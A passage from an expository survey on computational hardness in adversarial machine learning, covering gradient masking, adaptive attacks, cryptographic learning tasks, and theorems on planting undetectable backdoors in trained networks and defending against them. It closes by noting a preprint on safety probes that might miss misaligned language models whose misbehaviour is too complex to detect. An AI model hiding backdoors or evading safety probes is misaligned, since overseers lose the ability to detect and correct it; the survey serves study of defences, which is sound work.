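Lagarias, in *Performance Analysis of Shamir's Attack on the Basic Merkle-Hellman Knapsack Cryptosystem*, proved that for any fixed rate of transmitting information, one variant of the attack fails on at most a fraction c/n of the keys, for some constant c. Ernest Brickell later broke the version of the cipher that disguises the list with several successive multiplications. Brickell, and separately Lagarias and Odlyzko, also found ways to solve many subset-sum problems that have large numbers but,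 unlike the cipher's, no hidden structure.

### What cryptographers took from it

The NP-completeness of subset sum concerns all lists, but Merkle and Hellman's keys all came from an easy kind of list. Before the attack, Shamir's *On the Cryptocomplexity of Knapsack Systems* had asked for a complexity theory that is "less worst-case oriented" and that takes account of the extra conditions a cipher needs. According to Bogdanov and Trevisan, Shamir also pointed out that a cipher is insecure if an attacker can quickly break two thirds of the keys, even if the rest take so long that the average time is enormous. A security estimate therefore has to consider how long it would take to break the easiest 1% of keys.

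Gilles Brassard had shown, in Odlyzko's summary, essentially that if breaking such a cipher were NP-hard, NP would equal coNP. The intuition is that for a properly encrypted message, the message itself is short evidence for either answer to a question such as "is the first bit a 1?", and NP-hard problems probably don't have short evidence for both answers. Breaking Merkle–Hellman was therefore probably easier than the general subset-sum problem from the start.

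A cipher can be NP-hard to break and still be insecure. Bogdanov and Trevisan recount that Shimon Even, Yacov Yacobi and Abraham Lempel devised a cipher for which a method that breaks every key would solve an NP-complete problem, but the three also knew of a method that breaks almost every key.

Because of these failures, the modern definition of a one-way function requires hardness on random instances, so a method that works on even 1% of them disqualifies a candidate. Worst-case hardness is still useful if someone proves that it carries over to random instances. Miklós Ajtai did this in 1996 for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anyone who can solve random instances of his problem can solve every instance of a related one, but the related problem isn't known to be NP-complete.

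### Gradient masking

Defenders of neural networks have usually relied on the failure of a standard attack, which is weaker evidence than an NP-hardness result. By 2018, attacks such as PGD had become the usual test, so a defence that survived one looked robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that many defences had survived because they spoiled the gradient that the attack follows. Researchers call this gradient masking, and the paper uses "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design makes the gradient useless.

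A network with one input pixel shows how this happens. Suppose the network gives the correct class as long as its score, 110 − x, is positive, where x is the pixel's brightness. At x = 101 and a radius of 8, the brightness can rise only to 109, so the network is locally robust. A defender then rounds the brightness to the nearest multiple of 16, hoping to erase small perturbations. This changes 101 to 96 and raises the score from 9 to 14. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero, PGD never moves from its starting point, and the defence appears to work perfectly.

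But any brightness from 105 up to the limit of 109 rounds to 112, and the score becomes −2. The defence has created an adversarial example where there was none, and one that PGD does not find. The attacker can find it with a small change to the attack, computing the score with the rounding in place but the gradient as if the rounding step returned its input unchanged. That gradient correctly shows that a brighter pixel lowers the score. Two steps of size 2 take the pixel to 105, and the class changes.

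Athalye and colleagues call the general method backward pass differentiable approximation. Against defences that alter the image or the network at random, they averaged gradients over many random draws, because a single gradient reflects only one draw. Against defences that put the image through a long repeated calculation, which makes gradients vanish or explode, they searched over a different set of variables for which the gradient does neither.

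"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) tested the nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations that claimed, without a proof, to be robust against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The paper's new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, at the perturbation radii the defenders had chosen.

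| What the defence did | Images | Accuracy under the new evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded each brightness value as a string of bits | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Cropped, compressed or reassembled the image | ImageNet | 0% |
| Switched off parts of the network at random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Resized and padded the image at random | ImageNet | 0% |
| Flagged images with unusual patterns inside the network | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
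| Moved the image towards more typical images | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Replaced the image with a generative model's closest output | MNIST | 55% |
| Trained on another network's adversarial examples | CIFAR-10 | 15% |
| Trained on PGD's adversarial examples | CIFAR-10 | 47% |

The defences in the last two rows didn't rely on obfuscated gradients. Some of the others were also proposed with adversarial training added, but the table gives their results without it. The rows use different radii and datasets, so their results can't be used to rank the defences.

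Athalye and colleagues argue that the principle behind this defence has an accuracy of 0%, because adversarial examples exist among the generative model's own outputs. The defence still had 55% accuracy against their attack because its search didn't reliably find the closest output. A defender has no reason to expect this remaining robustness to last.

Some simple checks would have raised suspicion earlier. A many-step attack should beat a one-step attack, and an attacker who can see the network should beat one who cannot. Random guessing should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. Attacks should succeed more often as the radius grows, and always succeed when it is unlimited, because the attacker can then replace the whole image. When a defence fails one of these checks, the attack has probably got stuck.

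*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) distinguishes defences that increase accuracy from those that only make attacks harder (masking), and notes that the two are hard to tell apart. Masking is likely if attackers without access to the network do well while those with access fail, but a defence can also combine some masking with some real improvement. The paper gives no credit for the added difficulty because adversarial examples still exist.

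That standard is too strict, since no public-key cipher would meet it. A better objection to the seven defences is that they made the problem hard for one algorithm but not for a slightly different one. Their designers had much less evidence that the problem was hard than Merkle and Hellman, who could at least point to decades of work on problems like subset sum.

Researchers responded by asking defenders to test against adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen later defences whose designers had all attempted such tests, and circumvented every one. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and they concluded that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated. A defender's own failure to break her defence is therefore also weak evidence that it is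 secure, particularly if she spent much more time building it than attacking it. Since 2025, researchers re-testing published language-model defences with adaptive attacks have reported a similar pattern.

### An attacker limited to gradients

Mądry and colleagues made the claim about attackers' limits more carefully, restricting it to attackers who use only first-order information, meaning the values and gradients of the network's loss. They argued that a network trained to resist PGD would resist all such attackers. Their argument rests on the conjecture that no attack using only gradients finds a much higher loss than PGD does. They supported this conjecture with the experiment on 100,000 random starting points.

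Their comparison with cryptography's attacker is limited, because a polynomial time limit covers every efficient algorithm, including those not yet invented, while a restriction to gradients excludes some efficient algorithms that an actual attacker can use. Taken literally, the restriction would also make the rounding defence secure, because its gradient is zero. The attack that defeats it follows the gradient of a slightly different function. The guarantee is therefore meaningful only for networks whose gradients are informative. Athalye and colleagues judged that Mądry's networks meet this condition, and noted that the original evaluation had included all of their checks for masking.

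The result also does not give the kind of protection that a cipher does. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack was 46%, so it misclassified more than half of the images, including those it gets wrong without an attack. On MNIST the accuracy under attack was 89%. Adversarial training may help mostly by removing adversarial examples, rather than by making them hard to compute. In small networks, it made the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example several times larger, which supports this reading.

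Mądry and colleagues released their networks and invited others to attack them, and the networks have held up well by the standards of the field. Athalye and colleagues got the CIFAR-10 accuracy down to 47%, which was no improvement on the original attacks. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines three gradient attacks with one that uses random search. It reduced the CIFAR-10 accuracy to about 44% and the MNIST accuracy to about 88%. AutoAttack is still a common test in 2026.

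A drop of two or three percentage points is small next to the collapse of the seven masked defences. It also suggests that the conjecture about PGD is roughly right for these networks, although exact comparisons on small networks show that it can be far off for an individual image. Capable people have now tried to reduce the surviving accuracy and mostly failed, which is the same kind of support that a cryptographic assumption has. This support covers far less, though, because each newly trained network needs its own attacks, whereas many ciphers can rely on one assumption about factoring. It also covers only the kind of change used in training. Athalye and colleagues point out that training against ℓ∞ perturbations gives limited robustness under other distance measures.

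### Defences with a secret key

The attackers in these evaluations know the whole system except for any random choices it makes while running. A cipher's designer also assumes that attackers know the method, but not the key. Several researchers have tried to give neural networks a key, for example by scrambling blocks of pixels in a secret pattern before the image reaches the network.

Keeping a network's weights secret helps somewhat even without a key. When attackers had to build their adversarial examples on a different network, the CIFAR-10 accuracy of Mądry's model was 64% instead of 46%. But many attacks still succeeded, and the advantage disappears if someone steals the weights.

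Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, describe a system that tries to detect adversarial examples rather than classify them correctly. It multiplies each pixel's brightness, between 0 and 1, by a power of ten and rounds the result to a neighbouring prime number, with a secret bit for each pixel deciding whether to round down or up. With a scale of 100, a brightness of 0.38 becomes 37 or 41. The system then compares the image's nearest neighbours among these rounded images with its nearest neighbours in the network's internal representation. An adversarial perturbation moves the image a long way in the internal representation but very little among the rounded images, and the detector looks for that mismatch.

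The detector was right more than 95% of the time against twelve of thirteen ordinary attacks, and 86% of the time against the other, a Gaussian blur. Kaul and colleagues also tested adaptive attackers who know the architecture but not the secret bits. These attackers assume a probability distribution over the bits and try to shrink the mismatch. Against these attackers, detection fell to between 84% and 90%.

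A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of these bits, far too many to guess, but an attacker might not need to guess them correctly. At a scale of 10,000, the paper's example, neighbouring primes are at most 36 apart, so a wrong bit changes a pixel's rounded value by at most 0.0036, less than one of the 255 brightness steps. An attacker who picks all the bits at random can therefore compute a rounded image almost identical to the defender's, and it will probably have much the same neighbours. The bits would matter more at a coarser scale.

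Giving the attacker the bits is one way to test whether the protection comes from the geometry or the key. If detection stays between 84% and 90%, the geometry provides the protection and the key adds little. If detection collapses, the protection depends entirely on the key, and the defender then has to show that the system's answers don't leak it. Both adaptive tests that Kaul and colleagues describe withhold the bits, so they cannot tell which is the case.

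The "provable" in the title refers to the geometry. Kaul and colleagues prove lower bounds on the mismatch that an adversarial example causes, under assumptions about the network. One of these bounds depends on the spread of distances from the adversarial example to its neighbours. The attacker can influence that spread, and if he keeps it small enough, the bound falls to zero. None of the theorems in the main text shows that fooling the detector would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. The rounding is accurately described as "cryptographically inspired", but the method has none of the evidence that supports an actual cipher. Cryptographers would also regard an error rate of 10% to 16% as a break if even a small part of those errors were missed attacks.

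In other settings, secret keys do protect data. A bank can use a key to compute a short tag for a message, and anyone who alters the message without knowing the key will almost certainly fail to produce a matching tag. Such schemes rest on well-tested assumptions. They work because the legitimate sender tags the message before anyone alters it. A stop sign has no such tag when a car's camera photographs it, so the defender has to recognise an altered image without knowing what the original looked like.

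Nobody appears to have proved that fooling a secret-key defence for an ordinary image classifier would mean breaking a cryptographic assumption. The known proofs of this kind are for learning tasks that researchers designed for the purpose by building digital signatures into the data.

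## Learning tasks built to be hard for the defender or for the attacker

From 2018 on, several groups of theorists designed artificial learning tasks in which one side's problem is provably hard, usually under a cryptographic assumption. In some of these tasks no efficient learner can find a robust classifier, and in others, including those that use digital signatures, no efficient attacker can find an adversarial example. Both kinds of task use nearly the same tools, so we can directly compare how researchers interpret hardness for the defender and hardness for the attacker.

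### Four explanations for vulnerable classifiers

Sébastien Bubeck, Eric Price and Ilya Razenshteyn asked why every known training method left classifiers vulnerable. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* they listed four possible explanations:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. One exists, but finding it takes too much training data.
3. A modest amount of data is enough to identify one, but the computation is infeasible.
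4. Finding one is feasible, and nobody has discovered the right algorithm yet.

They took human vision as evidence against the first explanation, since people classify images with a low error rate and seem to be robust.

Against the second, they proved that if a robust classifier exists, a learner with unlimited time needs relatively few examples to find it, a number that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers. Suppose there are 2ᵈ candidates, where d is the number of values in the input, and one of them never errs under attack. A candidate that errs on at least 10% of examples gets n random examples all right with probability at most 0.9ⁿ, so the expected number of such candidates left after n examples is at most 2ᵈ · 0.9ⁿ. This falls below 1 when n exceeds about 6.6d, which is about 20,000 examples for an input of 3,072 values.

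The learner in this proof has to score every candidate, and scoring one candidate on one example means deciding whether an adversarial example exists nearby, which is the same problem the attacker faces. The theorem's bound on the number of examples needed can also be large. For data that resemble the output of a neural network fed with random noise, the bound grows with the number of weights in that network times its number of layers. With 10 million weights and 20 layers, that product is 200 million, before constants and logarithmic factors. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that 50,000 images are too few to learn a robust classifier.

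Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn supported the third explanation with a task of their own. They proved that the task is hard in the statistical query model, where the learner submits a function and receives its average over the data, up to a small error, but never sees individual examples. Logistic regression and gradient descent both fit this description. Each class in the task is a cloud of points that looks Gaussian except along a few hidden directions, and even along those, many of its averages match the Gaussian's. A query therefore almost never reveals the hidden directions. A robust learner would need exponentially many queries, even if the answers were exponentially precise.

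The statistical query model leaves out algorithms that don't work by averages, such as nearest-neighbour classification and exact solving of linear equations. Exact solving is efficient even on some problems that are exponentially hard in the model. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn believed that their task was hard for every algorithm but couldn't prove it. The robust classifier in their task tolerates only perturbations of length slightly below √(log d), where d is the number of input dimensions. With constants set to 1, that is less than 3 for an input of 3,072 numbers, whose length is about 55.

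### A bit that gives the label away

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) replaced the restricted model with a cryptographic assumption, so the hardness applies to every efficient learner. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient algorithm can tell from a truly random string. Suppose class 0 consists of random strings of 200 bits, and class 1 of the generator's outputs from seeds of 100 bits. There are only 2¹⁰⁰ outputs among 2²⁰⁰ strings, and fewer than one random string in 10¹³ is within 10 flipped bits of any output. A classifier that checks whether its input is within 5 flips of an output is therefore almost always right, even after an attacker has flipped 5 bits. But that classifier would have to search through the seeds, and no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better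 than guessing.

The list of four omits the case in which a robust classifier exists, and can even be written down, but nobody can compute its answers in a reasonable time. To support the third explanation, Bubeck and colleagues needed a classifier that anyone who knows it can run efficiently. They used a generator whose construction involves the product of two secret primes. Someone who knows the primes can recognise the generator's outputs, but under a standard assumption related to factoring, someone who sees only examples cannot.

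In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) noticed that the classifier Bubeck and colleagues had presented as both efficient and maximally robust is efficient only against a constant number of bit flips. The primes help it recognise an exact output, so if an attacker may have flipped some bits, it has to try every way of flipping them back. For 1,000 bits and 10 flips, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways. Degwekar and colleagues fixed this with error-correcting codes, which add redundancy so that a decoder can undo a limited number of changes. They also showed that one-way functions are a sufficient assumption.

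A toy version of their task has inputs of 10 bits and a secret function F on pairs of bits:

F(00) = 1, F(01) = 0, F(10) = 0, F(11) = 1

To make an input of class y, one picks a random pair x and computes a bit t, which equals F(x) for class 0 and the opposite for class 1. The input consists of y itself, followed by each bit of x and then t, each written three times. For class 1 and x = 10, F(x) is 0, so t is 1 and the input is

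1 111 000 111

A learner quickly discovers that the first bit is the label, and this rule is always right on unaltered inputs. An attacker who may flip one bit can change 1 111 000 111 to 0 111 000 111, and the rule then gives the wrong answer. Someone who knows F can ignore the first bit, take a majority vote in each group of three, and recover x = 10 and t = 1. Since t differs from F(10), the class is 1. This method gives the right class whichever single bit the attacker flips.

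In the toy example, a learner could memorise the four values of F. In the real construction, x is a long string and F is a pseudorandom function, whose values nobody can predict without a secret key. The learner practically never sees the same x twice, and it can't predict F on a new x any better than by guessing at random. Adversarial training doesn't help, because once the first bit is gone, the learner can only classify by predicting F. The attacker's task is trivial. In the full version, the robust classifier can tolerate changes to an eighth of the bits.

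Degwekar and colleagues also built tasks for which no efficient robust classifier exists, even for someone who knows every detail of the data. They did this by replacing F with a function that is hard to compute on average, which requires no cryptographic assumption. But without such an assumption, nobody can generate the data efficiently.

### Learning Parity with Noise and NP-hardness

Another construction by Degwekar and colleagues uses Learning Parity with Noise (LPN), the problem of recovering a secret string of n bits from examples. Each example lists a random set of positions, with a label for whether the secret has an odd number of 1s there, but some labels are wrong. If all the labels were correct, Gaussian elimination would recover the secret from slightly more than n examples. When a constant fraction of them are wrong, the best known algorithms take close to exponential time.

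In their task, class 0 consists of the strings that satisfy a hidden set of parity equations, and class 1 consists of the same strings with every bit flipped. Gaussian elimination easily separates the classes. Once an attacker flips some bits at random, telling them apart becomes as hard as learning parity with noise (LPN), even though the learner knows the data well enough to generate new examples of both classes.

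Nobody has proved that LPN is NP-hard, though Marro and Lombardi call it that. As Degwekar and colleagues explain, the NP-hard problem is decoding linear codes in the worst case, where the code and the corrupted string can be anything. LPN uses a random code and random errors, and its hardness is a conjecture. The Merkle–Hellman cipher was broken even though the general problem behind it is NP-hard, but LPN has a much better record. The conjecture also requires enough noise, because LPN becomes easy when the share of false statements falls below roughly (log n)/n. An efficient algorithm for LPN would remove this barrier to robust learning without settling whether P = NP.

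Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao showed in 2008 why it is difficult to base the hardness of learning directly on NP-hardness. A proof using certain standard kinds of reduction would imply that the polynomial hierarchy, which contains NP and Σ₂ᵖ, collapses to a fixed level, and most complexity theorists doubt that it does. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) avoids this obstacle by considering only learners with little data.

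The task hides the solution of a satisfiability formula in the labels. Each useful example contains the formula and a position i, and its label is the i-th bit of the formula's first solution after encoding with an error-correcting code. A learner with unlimited time needs only a few examples, because it can read the formula from one useful example and solve it by brute force. An efficient learner can recover most of the solution from the labels if it has a number of examples proportional to the number of variables.

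Between these two cases, learning is hard. If an efficient learner needed only 20 examples, anyone could solve a formula by trying all 2²⁰ (about a million) ways to label them, running the learner on each and checking whether the result contains a solution. With 1,000 examples there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, too many to try, so the argument fails. Blanc and colleagues conclude that a learner whose number of examples grows only logarithmically needs more than polynomial time, unless randomized algorithms can solve NP problems efficiently.

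The examples in this theorem can be random, but the hardness is still worst-case because the learner has to succeed on every formula. The theorem doesn't concern adversarial examples, and more data removes the difficulty, whereas no polynomial number of examples helps in the tasks of Degwekar and colleagues. So the 2025 result doesn't show that robust learning is NP-hard, and the hardness of learning from plentiful random data still rests on average-case assumptions.

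### Inputs that carry a signature

Sanjam Garg, Somesh Jha, Saeed Mahloujifar and Mohammad Mahmoody used the same tools to hinder the attacker in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*. They start from any learning task and any classifier for it that has adversarial examples, and attach a digital signature to each input. A private key produces the signatures, and anyone with the public key can check them. Without the private key, nobody can efficiently produce a valid signature for a new message.

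Whoever generates the data creates a fresh pair of keys for each input x, signs x and then discards the private key. The full input consists of x, the signature and an error-corrected copy of the public key. The new classifier recovers the public key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, it returns the old classifier's answer for x, and otherwise it reports tampering. No attack available to an efficient attacker works.

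- Changing only the signature leaves x, and therefore the answer, as it was.
- Changing x requires a valid signature for the new x, which means forging one.
- Replacing the public key with one whose private key the attacker knows requires too many changes, because the decoder repairs small ones.

An attacker with unlimited time can try every possible signature until one is valid, so adversarial examples still exist. Suppose x is a black-and-white image of 784 pixels, the signature has 128 bits, and the code repairs up to 1,000 flipped bits. If 10 flips in x fool the old classifier, an unlimited attacker can fool the new one with at most 138 flips, 10 in x and up to 128 in the signature, while an efficient attacker fails even with 1,000. The classifier holds no secret, so unlike the secret-key defences, it is no weaker against an attacker who has a complete copy of it.

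A budget of 1,000 flips is enough to replace the whole image, which shows that the protection does not depend on recognising pictures. The system rejects any altered image, even if dust on the lens changed only one pixel. Garg and colleagues count a rejection as a failed attack, but acknowledge that a system reading traffic signs has to give some answer. Counting rejections this way is reasonable when a person can look at the rejected inputs.

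In a second task, designed for that case, the label is whether the signature is valid. Inputs of class 1 contain many copies of a valid signature, inputs of class 0 contain many copies of an invalid one, and the classifier answers 1 if it finds at least one valid copy. An attacker with limited computing power can't destroy all the copies within his budget or forge even one. An attacker with unlimited computing power can forge one and so fool the classifier on every input of class 0, half of all inputs. The task is unrelated to any natural classification problem.

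Garg and colleagues combined the two lines of work by adding signatures to a task on which no efficient learner finds a robust classifier. In the resulting task, every classifier that an efficient learner produces is vulnerable to an unlimited attacker, but there is a classifier that no efficient attacker can fool.

#### Efficient attacks when coordinates are independent

A year earlier, two of the four researchers had published a result that favours attackers. In *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) considered inputs with n independent coordinates. They proved that if a classifier is wrong on some constant share of such inputs, a polynomial-time attack can make it wrong on almost all of them by changing on the order of √n coordinates.

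If inputs record 10,000 fair coin tosses and a classifier is wrong whenever there are more than 5,116 heads, it is wrong about 1% of the time. About 99% of inputs have at least 4,884 heads, so an attacker can cause an error on any of those by turning at most 233 tails into heads, which is 2.3% of the coordinates. When the errors follow no simple rule, the attack goes through the coordinates in order. At each one, it samples random values for the remaining coordinates to estimate the probability of an error, and it changes the current coordinate if another value would make an error noticeably more likely or if the present value makes one noticeably less likely.

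The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. The proof bounds the average number of changes by

(2/μ) · √(n · ln(2/(1 − ρ)))

where μ is the original error rate and ρ the one the attacker wants. Going from 1% to 99% with n = 10,000 gives about 46,000 changes, more than there are coordinates, and the bound falls below n only when n exceeds about 212,000. The bound on the running time grows like n¹². As a description of what an attacker could do in practice, "polynomial-time" is as unreliable here as "NP-hard" is elsewhere.

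Mahloujifar and Mahmoody wrote that they had proved "strong barriers" against basing robustness on computational hardness. The later construction avoids these barriers because a valid signature depends on the rest of the input, so the input's coordinates aren't independent.

### What hardness for either side would imply

Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse. Suppose an efficient robust classifier exists for some task, but no efficient learner can find one because a single efficient method of perturbing inputs defeats every classifier such learners produce. Applying this method to both classes gives two sets of perturbed inputs. The sets are very different, since the robust classifier can separate them, yet no efficient algorithm that has only examples can tell them apart. An earlier theorem shows how to build a one-way function from any such pair, as long as an efficient procedure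 can generate the data.

They call this a win-win because either someone can learn a robust classifier efficiently, or the task can be used to build new cryptography. They would find it "very surprising" if ordinary image classification could be used this way, so they lean towards the fourth explanation, that a good learning algorithm exists and nobody has found it yet.

The argument requires one perturbation method that works against every classifier, such as erasing the first bit, but attacks used in practice, such as PGD, adapt to the classifier. Degwekar and colleagues say they don't know whether hardness against adaptive attackers also implies cryptography, so robust learning of images could be intractable without yielding a one-way function.

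Garg and colleagues proved a similar converse for the attacker. Suppose adversarial examples exist for noticeably more inputs than an efficient attacker can exploit. One can then generate hard problems by training the classifier, drawing a test input and writing the question "is there an adversarial example near this input?" as a satisfiability formula. After some amplification, nearly all of these formulas have a solution, but efficient algorithms almost never find one. Some NP problems must then be hard on average, so a defender who claims that computational difficulty protects the classifier from efficient attackers needs more than the NP-hardness of attack.

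This second converse yields hard problems but not necessarily one-way functions, so it is compatible with Pessiland, Impagliazzo's world without cryptography. It is also less surprising than Degwekar and colleagues' result, because most cryptographers already believe that NP is hard on average. It would be surprising, though, if networks trained on photographs produced such hard problems by accident. Degwekar and colleagues apply the same intuition to learners, and it counts equally against both kinds of hardness.

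### How the researchers described their results

| Work | Whose problem is hard | Main assumption | View of natural data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn | Learner's | The learner sees only averages | Whether the hardness extends to natural data is the most important open question |
| Degwekar and colleagues | Learner's | One-way functions, or LPN | Natural tasks with a robust classifier are probably learnable |
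| Garg and colleagues | Attacker's | One-way functions that take exponential time to invert | The approach is promising, but image classification is open |
| Mahloujifar and Mahmoody | Neither (the attack is efficient) | Independent coordinates | The result covers "many natural settings" |

Each group was more confident in its headline claims than in its discussion of natural data. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn had only one designed task when they wrote that adversarial examples "may be an unavoidable byproduct of computational limitations of learning algorithms". Garg and colleagues, who also had only designed tasks, wrote that their work suggests "we are living in the better world", where hardness can help defenders.

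These theorists don't show the bias the critic describes. Degwekar and colleagues define a hard learning task so that a perturbation counts only if an efficient attacker can find it, because they don't consider adversarial examples that nobody can find a problem. *Defense Through Diverse Directions*, which proposes a practical defence, doesn't count the difficulty of finding adversarial examples in the defender's favour. Marro and Lombardi's slip about LPN makes the defender's obstacle look more firmly established than it is, but a single slip is weak evidence of a pattern.

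### Whether images or text resemble these tasks

On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy of Kaulen's networks was between about 35% and 66%, depending on the radius, while guessing gives 10%. If the robust signal in images were pseudorandom, no classifier that people can train would beat guessing under attack. Efficient training therefore recovers much of the robust signal in CIFAR-10, whereas it recovers none in the designed tasks.

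A weaker version of the third explanation is still possible. People classify most of these images correctly, and their visual system might rely on something that is infeasible to learn from labelled examples, much like the secret key in the designed task. The certified figures can neither exclude nor confirm this, because they show only that part of the signal is easy to learn, and too little data or a poor algorithm would produce the same shortfall.

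The tasks built to be hard for the attacker fail a similar test, and their inputs carry signatures, which photographs do not. If networks hid adversarial examples as well as signatures do, efficient attacks would do much worse than exact solvers. On the small networks in UG100, the attacks came within a few per cent of the exact results on average, in the cases where the solver finished.

Ordinary text doesn't fit either construction. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's attack isn't guaranteed to work on text or images, because it assumes independence, and neighbouring words and pixels depend on each other. Some text does have cryptographic structure. No efficient learner could sort encrypted messages by topic without the key, and a signed email resembles the inputs that Garg and colleagues designed. But people added the cryptography deliberately in these cases, and a program can check a signature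 without learning from examples.

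## Hidden backdoors and networks with cryptographic hardness

In those designed tasks the cryptography is in the data, but a trainer can also put it in the network. Many organisations use networks that another company trained. A dishonest trainer can leave a backdoor in such a network, which lets whoever holds a secret control the outputs. Several theorems show that users cannot detect certain backdoors in a reasonable time, so here the hardness favours the attacker.

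### Backdoors that no efficient test detects

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays a company to train a network for loan decisions. The bank can check the network's accuracy on its own records, but this reveals little about rare inputs. The company keeps a key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few unimportant digits. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm does noticeably better than guessing at whether a network came from the dishonest company or from honest training.

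The theorems differ in what they let the examiner see.

| Examiner's access | Networks covered | Assumption | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to queries | Any network, from any training method | One-way functions exist | No efficient examiner finds even one input on which the backdoored network and the original differ |
| All weights and training data | One hidden layer of cosine units with random weights | Certain lattice problems are hard | No efficient examiner can tell a backdoored network from an honest one |
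| All weights and training data | One hidden layer of ReLUs with random weights | Sparse PCA is hard: nobody can efficiently spot slight extra variation along a hidden direction that involves few coordinates | Same as for cosine units |

The theorem for query access covers every network because it places no conditions on the network's internals. The backdoored network checks for a digital signature, and a valid one lets the attacker in. Garg and colleagues had used such a check to keep attackers out. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the check from someone who reads the weights. That person may discover that the network has a backdoor but cannot use it without the private key.

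The theorems for weight access prove that the backdoor is completely hidden, but they cover far fewer networks. In both classes of network, the hidden layer stays random and training sets only the output layer. The company runs the honest method on the honest data and tampers only with the random numbers. The bank would therefore learn little from a proof that the company ran the agreed program, unless the bank had supplied the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, because practical training changes the initial weights. These backdoors are also easy to steal, because the key is a single change that works on every input. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change has the key.

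#### What this means for certificates

Suppose an honest training method produces networks with no adversarial examples within some radius, and a dishonest trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in these networks. The backdoored network has an adversarial example near every input, yet no efficient test can distinguish it from a robust one. An efficient verifier that never issues a false certificate can't certify any input on the backdoored network. If it certified, say, 60% of inputs on honest networks, anyone could use it to tell the two kinds apart. Every such verifier must therefore fail on almost all of the honest networks too.

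This is a stronger obstacle than NP-hardness, which implies only that an efficient verifier fails on some network, perhaps one that never arises. But programs like α,β-CROWN read the weights, so the theorem for query access doesn't apply to them. The argument from the theorems about weight access requires the honest method to produce robust networks with a random hidden layer, and there is reason to doubt that it does.

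#### Defences that skip detection

Goldwasser and colleagues also study ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. They prove that further training can fail, because a trainer can rebuild any network, with one extra layer and at most a constant-factor increase in size, so that gradient descent on any loss leaves its weights unchanged. A form of randomized smoothing works better, because its guarantee holds even if the underlying network has a backdoor. However, the user has to know roughly how large the trainer's changes to inputs can be, since a trainer who knows how much noise the user adds can prepare a backdoor that relies on larger changes.

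### Which classes of functions can be defended

A user could also leave the network unchanged and check each input as it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game over a class of yes/no functions.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from the class.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from the distribution.
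3. The attacker chooses a function f* from the class that differs from f at x* but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

The class is defendable if some detection method almost always wins. The trigger x* has to be random because an attacker who knew it from the start could choose an f with an oddity at x* and then remove the oddity, and the defender could not tell which of the two functions had been altered.

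Christiano and colleagues prove that, with unlimited computation, a class is defendable exactly when ε is much smaller than 1 divided by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender learns a new function from a sample of the suspect function's answers small enough that it probably includes none of the altered ones. She repeats this many times and rejects the input if most of the new functions disagree with the suspect one on it.

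For a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that alters one input in a million, the proof bounds the failure probability at about 1.5%. A network with 10 million weights probably has a VC dimension of at least 10 million, and the proof then guarantees a result better than random guessing only if the backdoor alters fewer than about one input in 300 million. The general method also takes exponential time.

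If an efficient algorithm can learn a class from examples, the defender can use it in the same way, which makes the defence efficient. Christiano and colleagues also found a natural class in which defence is faster than learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. Suppose that inputs are uniformly random, trees have at most 1,000 leaves, and f* may differ from f on at most one input in 2⁶⁰. The two trees give different answers on every input that reaches the same leaf as the trigger in both trees. At most one input in 2⁶⁰ can do so, which means at least one of the two leaves must be 30 or more checks deep. A random input reaches a leaf that deep in the honest tree with a probability below one in a million, so the defender can reject any input that does.

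Their negative result is that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing for Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which can express any efficient computation. The proof assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically. ReLU networks of similar size can compute any such circuit, so the class of all ReLU networks isn't efficiently defendable either. Other researchers have used cryptographic assumptions to prove that, for some language models, no efficient filter can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

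### The objection from honest training

These theorems concern a trainer who deliberately hides something. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, a preprint on detecting misaligned language models from their internal activations, Haralambiev (2026) attributes to critics the obvious objection that "SGD is not a cryptographer". SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method. In response, the paper hypothesizes that safety training might itself act as the adversary by pushing a model towards misbehaviour too complex to detect.

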